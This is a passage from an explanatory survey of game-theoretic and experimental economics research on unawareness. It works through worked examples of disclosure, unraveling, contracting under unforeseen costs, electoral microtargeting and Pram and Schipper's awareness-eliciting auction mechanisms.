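If she has never thought of dry years, she prepares only for wet ones and earns 1 on average. Once she has thought of dry years, she can choose the mixed plan and earn y. If she also gets a reliable forecast each spring, she can prepare for the right kind of year and earn 2. Becoming aware is therefore worth y − 1 to her, and the forecast is worth a further 2 − y. These add up to 1, so a higher y makes awareness worth more and the forecast worth less by the same amount.

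If she must divide a fixed amount of land between crops for wet years and crops for dry ones, y is 1, and knowing that dry years happen is worth nothing without a forecast. If she can prepare for dry years while barely reducing her wet-year crop, y is close to 2 and nearly the whole gain comes from awareness. Quiggin proves that the sum also does not depend on such details when there are more than two possible states, as long as the most the decision maker could earn in each state stays the same.

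The result depends on what the unaware farmer has in mind. Quiggin also considers a farmer who doesn't distinguish between wet and dry years and so thinks only of plans that earn the same in both. This farmer already chooses the mixed plan, so awareness doesn't benefit her in this example.

Quiggin also assumes that awareness comes with the right probabilities, which the theories of unawareness don't guarantee. Suppose only one year in ten is dry and the farmer has to divide her land. While she is unaware of dry years, she earns 1.8 on average. If somebody tells her about droughts and she comes to believe that most years are dry, she may plant everything for dry years and earn 0.2.

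Even correct beliefs may not protect her when other people are involved. Two farmers who fear different kinds of weather can insure each other, but a public forecast before they sign may ruin the deal by removing the risk they wanted to share. Galanis (2016), in *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness*, finds that when people are unaware of some possibilities, public information can make some strictly better off and others strictly worse off. Their awareness varies with the true state of the world, so it is itself a signal about that state. They misunderstand this signal, though not all in the same way, and using it removes opportunities to share risk. Who gains and who loses depends on what each person owned at the start. Galanis also identifies a condition under which public information harms everyone.

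Player II can lose from awareness too, if player I knows that he is aware. In the original concert game with p = 0.5, player I tells an unaware player II about the Mozart concert, and he goes there and gets 6. In the car version, where he already knows about the Mozart concert, player I keeps the car, and he goes to Bach and gets 1.

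## Disclosing verifiable facts to a buyer or voter who is unaware of them

Player II could look up the Mozart concert as soon as player I mentioned it. A buyer often can't check a seller's claims so easily, but the seller may be able to prove them with a certificate or a laboratory report. Some cities, for example, give restaurants hygiene scorecards that they may post on their doors. If a restaurant doesn't post its scorecard, customers may suspect that it scored badly, but only if they know that the scorecards exist.

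### Silence as bad news

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) model a seller who knows the quality of her goods and a buyer who knows only how likely each quality is. The better the goods, the more he wants to buy, and she always wants him to buy more. Before he decides, she can give him a certificate that narrows the quality down to a range, which may be wide but must include the true quality.

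They prove that this game has only one sequential equilibrium. Rêgo and Halpern extended this refinement, sequential equilibrium, to unaware players. In the equilibrium, the seller certifies a range whose lowest quality is the true one, and the buyer assumes the lowest quality in the range. He therefore always buys the right amount, even if she never states the quality exactly. Economists call this unraveling.

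Heifetz and colleagues show that prudent rationalizability gives the same result, so the players don't need correct beliefs about each other from the start. The rounds are easiest to follow in a version with four qualities, from 1 to 4, where the best number of units to buy equals the quality. The seller can give any list of qualities that includes the true one.

| Round | Player | What the round settles |
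|---|---|---|
| **1** | Buyer | After a precise message, he buys that number. After a vague one, he may believe that any quality on the list is the likely one |
| **2** | Seller | If the quality is 4, she says "4" |
| **3** | Buyer | After "3 or 4", he buys 3 |
| **4** | Seller | If the quality is 3, she says "3 or 4" |
| **5** | Buyer | After "2, 3 or 4", he buys 2 |
| **6** | Seller | If the quality is 2, she says "2, 3 or 4". If it is 1, she names all four |
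| **7** | Buyer | After all four, he buys 1 |

In round two, a seller whose goods have quality 4 can say "4" and sell four units for certain. Any vaguer message might lead the buyer to take fewer, and a cautious seller gives that some probability, so she says "4". By round three, the buyer expects this, so if he hears "3 or 4", he can rule out 4.

A seller with quality 3 could also say "3". But in round two she prefers "3 or 4", because she expects to sell at least three units with it and perhaps four. The next round rules out selling four, but by then the procedure has already eliminated the precise message. Heifetz and colleagues describe the surviving messages more loosely, as any range whose worst quality is the true one, but the buyer buys the same amount either way.

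Strong rationalizability isn't enough here, for the same reason as in the announcer game. The buyer may be certain that "3 or 4" means 4, and a seller with quality 4 may be certain that the buyer will read it that way.

The argument doesn't depend much on the kind of certificate. Heifetz and colleagues note that it works as long as the seller can prove each quality exactly if she wants to. It depends more on how far the players can reason, because n qualities take 2n − 1 rounds of reasoning.

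### How well buyers read a vague message

Seven rounds seems a lot to expect, given that few of Nagel's guessers got past the second step. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, tested the four-quality game on 372 participants at the University of California, Davis. Each played 30 games, with a random partner and role each time. The seller earned $4 per unit sold. The buyer saw a table of his payoffs. For goods of quality 3, for instance, he got $8, $12, $18 or $12 from buying one, two, three or four units.

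Half the participants played with four qualities throughout. The others played 15 games with only qualities 2 and 3, then 15 with all four. The table shows how often information unraveled, meaning that the true quality was the worst one on the seller's list and the buyer bought that many units.

| | Games 1 to 15 | Games 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Four qualities throughout** | 67.81% | 83.58% |
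| **Two qualities, then four** | 73.05% | 68.89% |

Random choices would have produced unraveling in about 12% of games with four qualities and 19% of games with two, so the theory predicts behavior well here. Participants improved with practice, but after 15 games of the simpler version with two qualities, they did no better with four than complete beginners.

Li and Schipper also estimated how many rounds of reasoning each choice reflected. In the first game with four qualities, 51% of sellers and 57% of buyers made choices that fit every round of the procedure. These figures tend to overstate how deeply players reasoned, because Li and Schipper credited each player with the deepest reasoning that could explain her choice. For example, a seller with quality 4 who says "4" is counted as completing every round, although two rounds are enough to reach that answer. Only 15% of sellers fit the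 theory in at least 26 of their 30 games, compared with 62% of buyers.

The gap between the roles may arise because a buyer can answer every message correctly by assuming the worst quality on the list, without thinking about the seller, while a seller has no equally natural rule. In theory, a seller whose goods are of the lowest quality names all four qualities, but an honest person might just say "1". The share of sellers' messages that fit the theory fell from 88% for the best quality to 35% for the worst.

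Other experiments have found less skeptical buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that people who receive no information tend to be too optimistic about what the other side is withholding. If buyers who hear "1, 2, 3 or 4" buy two units, a seller with quality 1 gains by being vague, and unraveling stops before it reaches the lowest quality.

A trusting buyer may become more skeptical after a few disappointments because he knows what the seller could have told him, but skepticism won't help a buyer with a fact he has never thought of.

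### A feature the buyer has never thought of

To study unaware buyers, Heifetz and colleagues add another dimension of quality. For example, a merchant's wine is either poor (L) or good (H), and may also be of a kind that keeps changing in the bottle. Time improves a good wine of this kind and ruins a poor one. L* and H* denote the wines that keep changing, and L0 and H0 those that don't. A fully informed buyer would buy, say, 1 case of L*, 2 of L0, 3 of H0 and 4 of H*.

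If the buyer is aware of both dimensions, this is the game with four qualities again, and unraveling reveals the wine's quality. But if he has never thought of wine changing in the bottle, he assumes that any poor wine is L0 and any good wine is H0. The seller knows this, and knows that a certificate about the change would make him aware that wine can change.

| Wine | A fully informed buyer buys | If she doesn't mention the change, he buys | If she proves what the wine is, he buys |
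|---|---|---|---|
| **L*** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **L0** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **H0** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **H*** | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The seller reveals the change if the wine is H*, because that sells a fourth case. If it is L*, she keeps quiet and sells two cases instead of one. A vaguer certificate that mentioned the change wouldn't help her, since an aware buyer who worked through the rounds of reasoning would assume the worst.

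The unaware buyer is just as skeptical about the qualities he is aware of. If the seller certifies only that the wine is "poor or good", he concludes that it is poor. But when she says only "poor", his information set lies in a less expressive tree, where wine has no other qualities. In that tree she has told him everything, so he infers nothing from her silence about other qualities.

For L0 and H0, the table shows a tie between speaking and keeping quiet, but caution can break it. Suppose the seller can name any list of possibilities that includes the truth. If the wine is H0, she sells three cases for certain by saying "good". In round two, she expects to sell at least three and perhaps four by saying "H0 or H*", so she mentions the change. In round four, she similarly says "L0, H0 or H*" if the wine is L0. By round six, she keeps quiet about the change only if the wine is L*. This is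 an illustrative calculation, not a published result. An aware observer could then infer from her silence that the wine is L*, while the buyer would think he has an ordinary poor wine.

*Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a study of how beliefs change as people become aware of new things, includes a similar example about a seller with a quality rating. If she discloses a rating that the buyer had never conceived of, he revises his beliefs in two steps, first adding the rating to the things he can think about and then taking account of its value. If she discloses nothing, the paper assumes that his beliefs stay exactly as they were. The ordered trees give the same result without a separate assumption.

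### Unaware buyers in the laboratory

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the prediction that information unravels when buyers are aware of both dimensions but not when they are unaware of one. It is hard to find something for such an experiment that participants have never thought of. Li and Schipper (2025) describe their solution in *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"*. Participants first played 15 games in which the goods had quality 2 or 3. In the sixteenth game, the goods also had a feature, "a" or "b", which nobody had mentioned before. Feature "a" made quality-3 goods more valuable to the buyer and quality-2 goods much less valuable.

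The four combinations correspond to L*, L0, H0 and H*. The table gives the buyer's payoffs in the Chinese sessions, in yuan.

| Units bought | 2 with "a" (L*) | 2 with "b" (L0) | 3 with "b" (H0) | 3 with "a" (H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| **2** | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| **3** | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| **4** | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

In the control treatment, both players learned about the feature and saw this table before the seller chose her message. In the unawareness treatment, only the seller saw it at first, and she read on her screen that the buyer did not know the feature existed. She could send one of ten messages, of which two were about the number alone and eight mentioned the feature. If she mentioned it, the buyer saw the table with her message. Otherwise his screen looked the same as in the previous 15 games, and he found out about the feature only after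 buying. A buyer who took two units of L* got 16 yuan, but would have got 28 with one unit.

Li and Schipper used one sample of participants in the United States and two in China. For the second Chinese sample, they added reminders to some screens that the seller's message had to include the truth.

Overall, as predicted, information unraveled when buyers were aware of both dimensions but not in the unawareness treatment. However, Li and Schipper found that the difference came from sellers who naively brought up the second dimension and buyers who were then confused by it.

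According to the theory, unraveling should fail because sellers of L* keep quiet and their buyers, still unaware, buy too much. Buyers who hear about the feature should read the message as skeptically as buyers in the control treatment did. In the experiment, however, the problem arose with the buyers who did hear about it. The result therefore supports the prediction that unawareness weakens unraveling, but gives little support to the theory's explanation. Comparing the two treatments can't separate these two causes, because both lower the rate of unraveling. To separate them, we would have to know how often sellers of L* kept quiet and what their buyers then did.

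The way buyers learned about the feature may explain some of the confusion. In both treatments, the number of qualities rose from two to four in the last game, a change participants in the 2020 experiment also found hard. But buyers in the control treatment could study the new table before the seller's message arrived, whereas newly aware buyers got both at once and had only one game to make sense of them. If more time or practice removed their confusion, any remaining failure of unraveling would be better evidence for the theory.

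Confused buyers can also change what a sensible seller should disclose. Suppose a share c of newly aware buyers choose from 1 to 4 units at random, averaging 2.5, and the rest reason correctly. Revealing H* then sells 4 − 1.5c units on average, compared with 3 if the seller keeps quiet. Mentioning the feature of L* sells 1 + 1.5c, compared with 2. If c is below two thirds, she should still reveal H* and hide L*. If c is above two thirds, she should do the reverse, so a seller of L* who mentions the feature isn't always making a mistake.

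### Markets with aware and unaware consumers

Most sellers face many customers, some of whom have thought of a problem that others haven't. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao 2014; journal version 2016) models a monopolist whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient. Some consumers know about the ingredient but not how much harm it does. The others have never thought of it and value the product as if it were harmless. The firm knows the level of harm and can disclose it truthfully through advertising at no cost. It must charge everyone the same price.

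If all consumers were aware, every firm would disclose, by the usual unraveling argument. Economists already knew that unraveling can stop early when disclosure is expensive. In a market with both aware and unaware consumers, it can stop early even when advertising is free, because an advertisement meant for aware consumers also reaches some unaware ones, who then want to buy less.

Let r be the share of consumers who are aware at the start and d the extra share who become aware if the firm advertises. Harm is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the product is valuable enough for the firm to sell to both groups, it discloses when the harm is no greater than

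t = r / (r + 2d).

For example, take r = 0.4 and d = 0.2, which gives t = 0.5. When a firm doesn't advertise, aware consumers infer that the harm lies between 0.5 and 1, so they expect 0.75. The average perceived harm across all consumers is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If a firm with harm 0.5 advertises, 60% of consumers know the true figure, and the average is again 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so this firm is indifferent between advertising and not. Firms with less harmful products gain from advertising, and firms with more harmful ones lose.

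Surprisingly, the formula implies that the firm discloses more often when it can aim its advertisements more precisely at consumers who already know about the ingredient, because d is then smaller. In the next table, 40% of consumers are aware at the start. The last two columns are averages over all levels of harm, calculated from the formula.

| Extra consumers an advertisement makes aware | Firm discloses if harm is at most | Consumers who learn the true level | Of these, previously unaware |
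|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1 | 40% | 0% |
| **10%** | 0.67 | 33% | 7% |
| **20%** | 0.5 | 30% | 10% |
| **60%** | 0.25 | 25% | 15% |

The last column is also a share of all consumers. Better targeting raises the number of consumers who learn the true level of harm, but lowers the number of previously unaware consumers who learn it. With perfect targeting, every firm discloses and no unaware consumer finds out about the harm. A regulator who counted only how often firms disclosed would miss this.

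Disclosure is also encouraged when more consumers are already aware. With d still at 0.2, raising r from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.64. Li and colleagues give the example of the 2008 Chinese milk scandal. After news coverage alerted consumers to the danger of melamine in milk powder, producers advertised that theirs contained none.

Greater awareness lowers the price, which benefits even the consumers who remain unaware. It also lowers the firm's profit, so if the firm has to pay to enter the market, it may stay out and leave consumers without the product. Even if the firm enters, the effect on total welfare is ambiguous, because a monopolist sells too little by charging too much, and unaware consumers partly offset this by buying too much.

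Li and colleagues compare two rules a regulator might impose. The first requires the firm to reveal that the ingredient exists, and the second requires it to reveal the level of harm as well. Without a rule, a firm never chooses to reveal only the ingredient's existence. If the first rule made everyone aware of the ingredient, unraveling would lead the firm to reveal the level of harm too, and the two rules would have the same effect. Otherwise, the second rule gives the firm the strongest incentive to make its product less harmful, but it is also the one that may keep the firm out of the market.

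### When an opponent can tell them

Only the seller can tell the wine buyer about the change in the bottle, and she loses by telling him if the wine is L*. A voter hears from at least two candidates, and one often wants him to know what another would like to hide.

Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, study elections in which voters have never thought of some issues and are unsure where the candidates stand. Candidates can send different messages to different voters (microtargeting). In the 2017 version, Schipper and Woo show that elections then turn out as if every voter were aware of all the issues and knew both candidates' positions.

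An example (not theirs) shows why. Candidate A would close the harbor to cruise ships, and candidate B would keep it open. No voter has thought of the harbor as an issue. The fishermen would like A's plan and the hotel owners would like B's, so A writes to the fishermen and B to the hotel owners. Each voter hears about the harbor from the candidate who gains by telling him, even though neither candidate tells everyone.

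Targeting therefore helps unaware voters because it can be used to reach them, whereas the monopolist discloses more under targeting because it can avoid the buyers who haven't thought of the ingredient. No competitor in the monopolist's model has a reason to reach those buyers.

Schipper and Woo find that the result about elections fails if candidates can't target their messages or if voters can't reason well enough about what they hear. Suppose A and B can only make public speeches, and there are as many fishermen as hotel owners. A candidate who mentions the harbor wins one group and loses the other, so it may never come up. Reasoning matters because a voter who hears about the harbor from A also has to ask why B hasn't shared a position with him. The 2012 version also shows, with examples, that the strength of electoral competition matters.

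When targeting is too limited or voters reason too little, negative campaigning can restore the result. If A may publicize B's position as well as her own, a voter no longer has to work out what B's silence means. An attack also makes the voter aware of the issue and leads him to ask where A stands on it. A will not raise the harbor if her own plan for it is even less popular than B's, but then B has a reason to raise it.

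## Raising awareness in contracts and mechanisms

A buyer who learns something new from her contractor can change the contract, whereas a voter who learns about the harbor from a candidate can only change his vote. The contractor therefore has to allow for a changed contract before he speaks. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has never thought of some of the costs her contractor might have. Their examples are a government ordering a new weapon system and an economics professor having her house remodeled.

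### What the contractor can tell her

The game has four steps:

1. The contractor learns his cost per unit. He is aware of every cost a contractor might have, and he knows which of them the buyer has thought of.
2. He sends her a list of possible costs. It must include the ones she knows and leave no gaps, but it need not add anything.
3. She offers a menu of contracts, each with a number of units and a total payment.
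4. He picks a contract or walks away.

When a contractor adds a cost to the client's list of possible costs, he tells her only that some contractors have that cost, not that he does. But she can now see that he could have left it out, so she considers which contractors would have wanted to tell her about it.

She offers a menu because she can't observe his cost. A low-cost contractor can always take the contract meant for a high-cost one, so she has to leave him enough profit that he won't. Economists call this profit an information rent.

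The following numbers are illustrative but fit Francetich and Schipper's assumptions. The contractor's cost per unit may be 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99, while quantities and payments are whole numbers. Costs are set a cent below whole numbers to break ties, so a contractor who gets 2 a unit at a cost of 1.99 strictly prefers working to walking away. The first unit is worth 9.5 to the buyer, the second 8.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the tenth. Further units add almost nothing.

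Suppose she has thought only of 0.99 and 1.99 and finds them equally likely. She pays the 1.99 contractor 2 a unit. Each unit she buys from him also adds 1 to the rent of the 0.99 contractor, who could pass for him. In general, she buys a unit from a contractor of a given type only if it is worth more to her than

his cost, rounded up + (probability of cheaper types) / (probability of his type).

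This is 1 for the 0.99 contractor, so she buys nine units. It is 2 + 1 = 3 for the 1.99 contractor, so she buys seven. Her menu is nine units for 16 or seven units for 14.

### Reverse Bayesianism

If the contractor now tells her about 2.99, how likely should she think it is? The general frameworks for games with unawareness leave this open. Francetich and Schipper don't fix the number either, but they restrict her beliefs in four ways:

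- **Log-concavity.** Her probabilities have a single peak and no holes. For three neighboring costs, the square of the middle probability is at least the product of the outer two.
- **Reverse Bayesianism.** The relative odds of the costs she already knew stay the same, as long as she still considers them possible.
- **Wariness.** If the list extends the range of costs upward or downward, she gives the new extreme some probability.
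- **Monotone supports.** Hearing of higher costs never shifts the range she considers possible downward.

Under reverse Bayesianism, a person who becomes aware of new possibilities keeps the odds among the old ones, just as Bayes' rule keeps the odds among the possibilities that remain after others are ruled out. The buyer thought 0.99 and 1.99 equally likely, so after hearing of 2.99 she may give each cost one third, or give the new one 20% and the others 40% each, but she can't decide that 0.99 is now twice as likely as 1.99. As long as she considers all three possible, log-concavity keeps the new one from getting more than a third. Karni and Vierø, among others, derived the rule from axioms about individual choice, one of which is that a person's attitude to risk doesn't change when she becomes aware of something.

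One objection is that the contractor's choice to tell her is itself evidence about his cost. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the rule only to costs she can't rule out by thinking about his motives. This answers much of the objection. But if one known type would certainly tell her and another only might, being told should shift her odds towards the first, which the rule doesn't allow.

They solve the game with a version of prudent rationalizability that includes these restrictions. The buyer's menu must also remain optimal if her probabilities change slightly, and she must keep considering any type who would certainly have spoken.

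### When she has missed the expensive types

Suppose the buyer learns that the cost could also be 2.99 and assigns each cost a probability of one third. She still buys nine and seven units from the types she already knew about, because the odds between them haven't changed. For the new type, the threshold is 3 + 2 = 5, so she buys five units.

| Cost per unit | Contract if he keeps quiet | Profit | Contract if he reveals 2.99 | Profit |
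|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 9 units for 16 | 7.09 | 9 units for 21 | 12.09 |
| **1.99** | 7 units for 14 | 0.07 | 7 units for 19 | 5.07 |
| **2.99** | None | 0 | 5 units for 15 | 0.05 |

The 2.99 contractor speaks because he would otherwise get no work. The other two sell the same number of units either way, but they speak because each can then pass for a 2.99 contractor, so the buyer has to pay each of them 5 more.

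Her payoff falls by 5 if the contractor's cost is 0.99 or 1.99. If it is 2.99, she pays 15 for five units worth 37.5 to her, instead of getting nothing. If the three costs are equally likely, her average payoff rises from about 21.7 to 25.8. But if fewer than about 18% of contractors are of the new type and she still assigns that type a probability of one third, she would have done better on average unaware of it. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't rule out this mistake, since it doesn't restrict the probability she assigns to the new cost.

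In the third round of elimination, the 2.99 and 1.99 contractors are certain to speak, since silence gives them at most a cent a unit. The 0.99 contractor must consider that the buyer might conclude that only a 2.99 contractor would have told her, and offer a single contract suited to that type. In this example the contract would be seven units for 21, which would give the 0.99 contractor 14.07, so he speaks. If the buyer valued the goods differently, the single contract might be so small that he would lose by speaking. The fifth round rules this out, because by then the buyer knows that the 1.99 contractor speaks too.

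Francetich and Schipper prove that with any number of costs, every contractor whose cost the buyer has missed tells her about all the costs she has missed, provided that these are all higher than the costs she knows. A contractor whose cost she already knew may keep quiet. In their counterexample, costs run from 0.99 to 4.99 and she has missed only the highest. She gives the four she knows probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. (The paper prints the first as 50%, but the calculation uses 5%.) A contractor with a cost of 0.99 earns 278.98 if he keeps quiet, but at most 277.92 if he speaks and she concludes that his cost must be 3.99 or 4.99.

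This calculation applies at round three, and later rounds appear to reverse it. As long as the buyer buys anything from the new type, a contractor with a cost of 2.99 gains by speaking, whatever the buyer believes. The buyer must therefore consider a cost of 2.99 possible, and the 0.99 contractor then earns at least 279.94 by speaking. So the counterexample seems to describe players who stop reasoning early, as real contractors may well do.

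### When she has missed the cheap types

Now suppose the buyer knows of 1.99 and 2.99, finds them equally likely, and has never thought of 0.99. By the same rule, she offers eight units for 22 or six units for 18. A 0.99 contractor takes the eight units. The table shows what each type earns if he keeps quiet, and what he earns after revealing 0.99 under two beliefs she might then hold.

| Cost per unit | He keeps quiet | She finds all three equally likely | She is sure his cost is 0.99 |
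|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 14.08 | 12.09 | 0.09 |
| **1.99** | 6.08 | 5.07 | 0 |
| **2.99** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |

The 1.99 and 2.99 contractors gain nothing from being compared with a cheaper one, so in round three we can conclude that they keep quiet. If she still hears that a contractor could be at 0.99, she knows in round four that a 0.99 contractor must have told her, and she offers him nine units for 9. In round five he foresees this offer and keeps quiet too.

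Francetich and Schipper prove that no contractor tells the buyer about the low costs she has missed, however many there are. Contractors with those costs all take the contract she designed for the lowest-cost type she knows, so she never learns that she could have paid less. This resembles the wine buyer's case, where unraveling failed because he drew no inference from a silence he couldn't notice. If the buyer had already thought of 0.99, she would have allowed for it in her menu without anyone mentioning it.

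After someone tells the buyer about a missing cost, she may suspect that there are others. In this model she can't act on that suspicion, because she can't consult another expert and can only design contracts for costs she has in mind. Francetich and Schipper remark that legislators rarely approve money for something unspecified. They also suggest testing their predictions in experiments, which would have to measure how newly aware people form their probabilities.

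### When the author of the contract knows more

The party who writes a contract often knows more than the other party. An employer may know of ways to work that her employee has never considered, and an insurer knows of more risks than most homeowners do. Francetich and Schipper review several models of this kind. In each, the informed party benefits from disclosure under the same condition as in the concert games, but what it gains and loses depends on the contract.

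Von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study an employer, or principal, who knows of actions that her employee is unaware of. If she tells him about them, she may get better work from him. But once he sees that he has a choice, she has to make the action she wants more attractive to him than all the others. If the better work is worth more to her than the extra pay this requires, she tells him.

Suppose an employee follows a routine, unaware that his effort can vary. The routine takes effort worth 1 to him and succeeds half the time, and the employer pays him a flat 1. If she tells him, he can also be careful, which takes effort worth 2.5 and succeeds 80% of the time, or slack off, which takes none and succeeds 20% of the time. She can't observe his effort or fine him, so she has to pay a bonus for success. He is careful only if the bonus is at least 5, which costs her 4 on average.

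If success is worth V to her, telling him gives her 0.8V − 4 and silence gives her 0.5V − 1. She tells him if V is above 10. Careful work would be worth the extra effort whenever V is above 5, so between 5 and 10 she keeps quiet about an improvement that could in principle benefit both. Nor can she tell him and then keep the routine at the old price. To stop him from slacking off, she would have to pay him about 1.67 on average instead of 1. (These numbers are illustrative, not von Thadden and Zhao's.)

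In Auster's 2013 model, the principal knows of events that the agent has not thought of and that reveal something about what he did. For example, a manager might know that a certain kind of customer complaint usually follows careless work. Writing complaints into the contract lets her reward care more precisely, but leaving them out lets her exploit his incomplete understanding of the job, perhaps because he overrates his chance of a bonus. She mentions the event when the improvement in incentives is worth more to her than exploiting his mistake.

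Filiz-Ozbay (2012) considers a risk-neutral insurer who knows of risks that the customer is unaware of. The insurer has an incentive to mention only some of these risks in the contract.

Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner 10,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, so covering it costs the insurer 100 on average. Once the homeowner has heard of floods, he will pay 20% more than the loss he expects. If he thinks the probability is p, he pays 12,000p for the cover, so the insurer gains by mentioning floods only if p is above about 0.83%. The insurer would therefore mention only the risks that he will take seriously enough, leaving him uninsured against those he would have underrated.

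An auctioneer may also prefer unaware bidders. Li and Schipper (2024) study a seller who charges an entry fee for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Before the auction, the seller can tell bidders about features of the object. Unaware bidders misjudge their chance of winning and the price they would pay. As Pram and Schipper (2025) describe the result in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, the best fee lets the seller profit from this mistake. The seller should tell bidders about the features only if the gain from higher bids and fees would outweigh this profit.

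### An adviser who leaves out the middle

In some cases the principal decides how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than she does. In Auster and Pavoni (2024), the agent knows what his options are and how well each performs, and he reveals only extreme options.

A client and her fund manager can illustrate why. The possible investments are rated for risk from 0 to 10. The client's ideal risk is 5 and the manager's is 8, and each prefers investments closer to their own ideal. At first she has thought only of a risk of 1. If he tells her about 8, she allows it, because 8 is closer to 5 than 1 is. If he also mentions 5, she tells him to choose 5. He therefore tells her about 8 but not 5. In this example, he reveals an option if it suits him and she prefers it to everything else she has in mind.

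The manager makes the client better off by giving her an option she prefers to what she had, but she would have gained more if she had heard about the middle of the scale. Lei and Zhao (2021) also find that an agent reveals only part of what the principal has missed. In their model, principals who are unaware of more contingencies let the agent choose from a larger set of projects.

### Paying bidders to mention things

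In the games discussed so far, informed parties choose whether to disclose, but the rules were not designed to make them do so. Pram and Schipper ask what rules would pool everyone's awareness. They start with an auction in which the usual rules fail.

For example, suppose the object is a plot of land near a planned railway, and only bidder 1 is aware of the railway. The plot is worth 2 to her. Bidder 2 values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if he were aware of the railway. In an ordinary second-price auction, bidder 1 wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If she mentioned the railway, bidder 2 would win at a price of 2 and she would gain nothing. She therefore keeps quiet and wins the plot, even though it would be worth more to bidder 2.

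Pram and Schipper replace the single bid with several reports:

1. Each bidder reports what the plot is worth and which considerations that value depends on. Bidder 1 reports 2 and mentions the railway. Bidder 2 reports 1.
2. A mediator combines all the considerations and announces the list to everyone.
3. Each bidder revises the report to cover the whole list. Bidders may add detail to what they said before but may not contradict it. Bidder 2 now reports 3.
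4. When nobody has anything to add, the plot goes to the bidder with the highest value. Bidder 2 gets it and pays 2, as in a second-price auction.
5. If one bidder was the first to cover the whole final list, and nobody matched her in that round, the others share the cost of a reward for her. Bidder 2 pays bidder 1 a reward of 1.

The reward equals the most that a bidder could lose by raising awareness, over all the values that the bidders might have. Here bidder 1 could gain at most 1 by pretending to know nothing of the railway, and in the worst case she gains nothing from the auction itself after mentioning it. The reward of 1 makes up the difference, so she has no reason to hide it. Bidder 2 pays 3 in all for a plot worth 3 to him, and the mechanism collects 2. (The paper's closing totals leave out his payment to bidder 1, but its own formula includes it.)

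Honest reporting is then at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. Pram and Schipper apply this test at each point a bidder reaches, because she can't plan at the start for considerations she hasn't heard of. The test resembles conditional weak dominance, but without rounds of elimination. Bidders don't need beliefs about the others, so the result doesn't depend on reverse Bayesianism or any other rule for forming new probabilities. If everyone reports honestly, the process takes at most three rounds.

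The designer can't promise a particular outcome for a situation she has never imagined, but the rules let her promise to choose whatever outcome gives the highest total value according to the final reports. A court could later check that she did.

### What the reports require

The mechanism relies on awareness being easier to elicit than ordinary information, because a bidder can pretend to know less than she does but can't describe a consideration she has never thought of. The designer therefore has to prevent lies in only one direction, and a large enough reward does that. This is why Pram and Schipper can get an efficient result even though one bidder's report changes what another thinks the object is worth, which usually makes efficient rules impossible.

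They also need several conditions that may not hold in practice. Bidders must care about money in the same way whatever else happens, and once everyone has the same considerations in mind, one bidder's value must not depend on what another knows. The mediator must know the range of possible values to calculate the reward. A bidder who has just heard about the railway must be able to work out at once what it means for her. Pram and Schipper admit that this can take considerable effort, and they leave the cost of finding out for later work.

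Bidders must also be willing to take part. In another of their examples, a bidder expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Her rival then points out something that makes the object worth 2 to her. She wins, pays 1 for the object and a reward of 2 to the rival, and ends up with −1. She would have joined at the start because she didn't foresee this. But a bidder who suspects that others know more than she does may stay away, although she would probably learn the most.

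The rewards add up to zero across the bidders, and with suitable payments for the object, the mechanism never runs a deficit. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen events are not in themselves an excuse for running over budget.

### Auctions for projects that nobody has fully described

In a reverse auction, firms compete to sell to a buyer and the lowest bid wins. Many people think auctions are unsuitable for complex projects because they give firms no chance to share what they know. In 2024, three US agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, proposed banning reverse auctions for complex design and construction work. Pram and Schipper propose making the exchange of ideas part of the auction.

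*Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, illustrates the reports with a project that has three cost items. Firm 1 has thought of items a and b, and firm 2 of b and c.

| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1, first report** | 23 | 41 | – | 64 |
| **Firm 2, first report** | – | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| **Firm 1, revised** | 23 | 41 | 16 | 80 |
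| **Firm 2, revised** | 25 | 38 | 29 | 92 |

(The 25 is an added figure to complete the example.) Based on the first reports, an ordinary reverse second-price auction would give firm 1 the job for 67, and firm 1 would discover during the work that its costs were 80. Under Pram and Schipper's rules, the mediator announces all three items and both firms revise their reports. Firm 1 still wins, but the buyer pays 92, so the firm can do the job at a profit. Nobody receives a reward, because neither firm on its own thought of all three items.

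In this version the buyer pays any reward herself, so a firm can't lose by taking part, even if it suspects that its rivals know more. The buyer has no such guarantee and may pay for awareness that raises the price.

Firms might also pad their reports with irrelevant items to earn the reward, so Pram and Schipper propose ignoring items that make no difference to the result. Relevant items are welcome even if, like the question about the ferry, they contain no information. For example, if a firm says there may or may not be an unexploded bomb near the station, a buyer who has never thought of bombs can ask every firm what it would charge to deal with one.

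Herweg and Schmidt (2020) propose a different procedure for projects with design flaws, using a neutral arbitrator. The buyer doesn't have to describe possible flaws in advance, but Francetich and Schipper point out that the arbitrator must be able to verify them afterwards. In real construction contracts, the two sides often disagree about flaws even after the event.

### One expert, one revelation at a time

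Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, studies how a buyer can get a single expert to reveal contingencies she hasn't thought of. In each round, the expert reveals something new and she proposes a contract, which he can accept or reject. The process ends when he rejects a contract or has nothing new to reveal.

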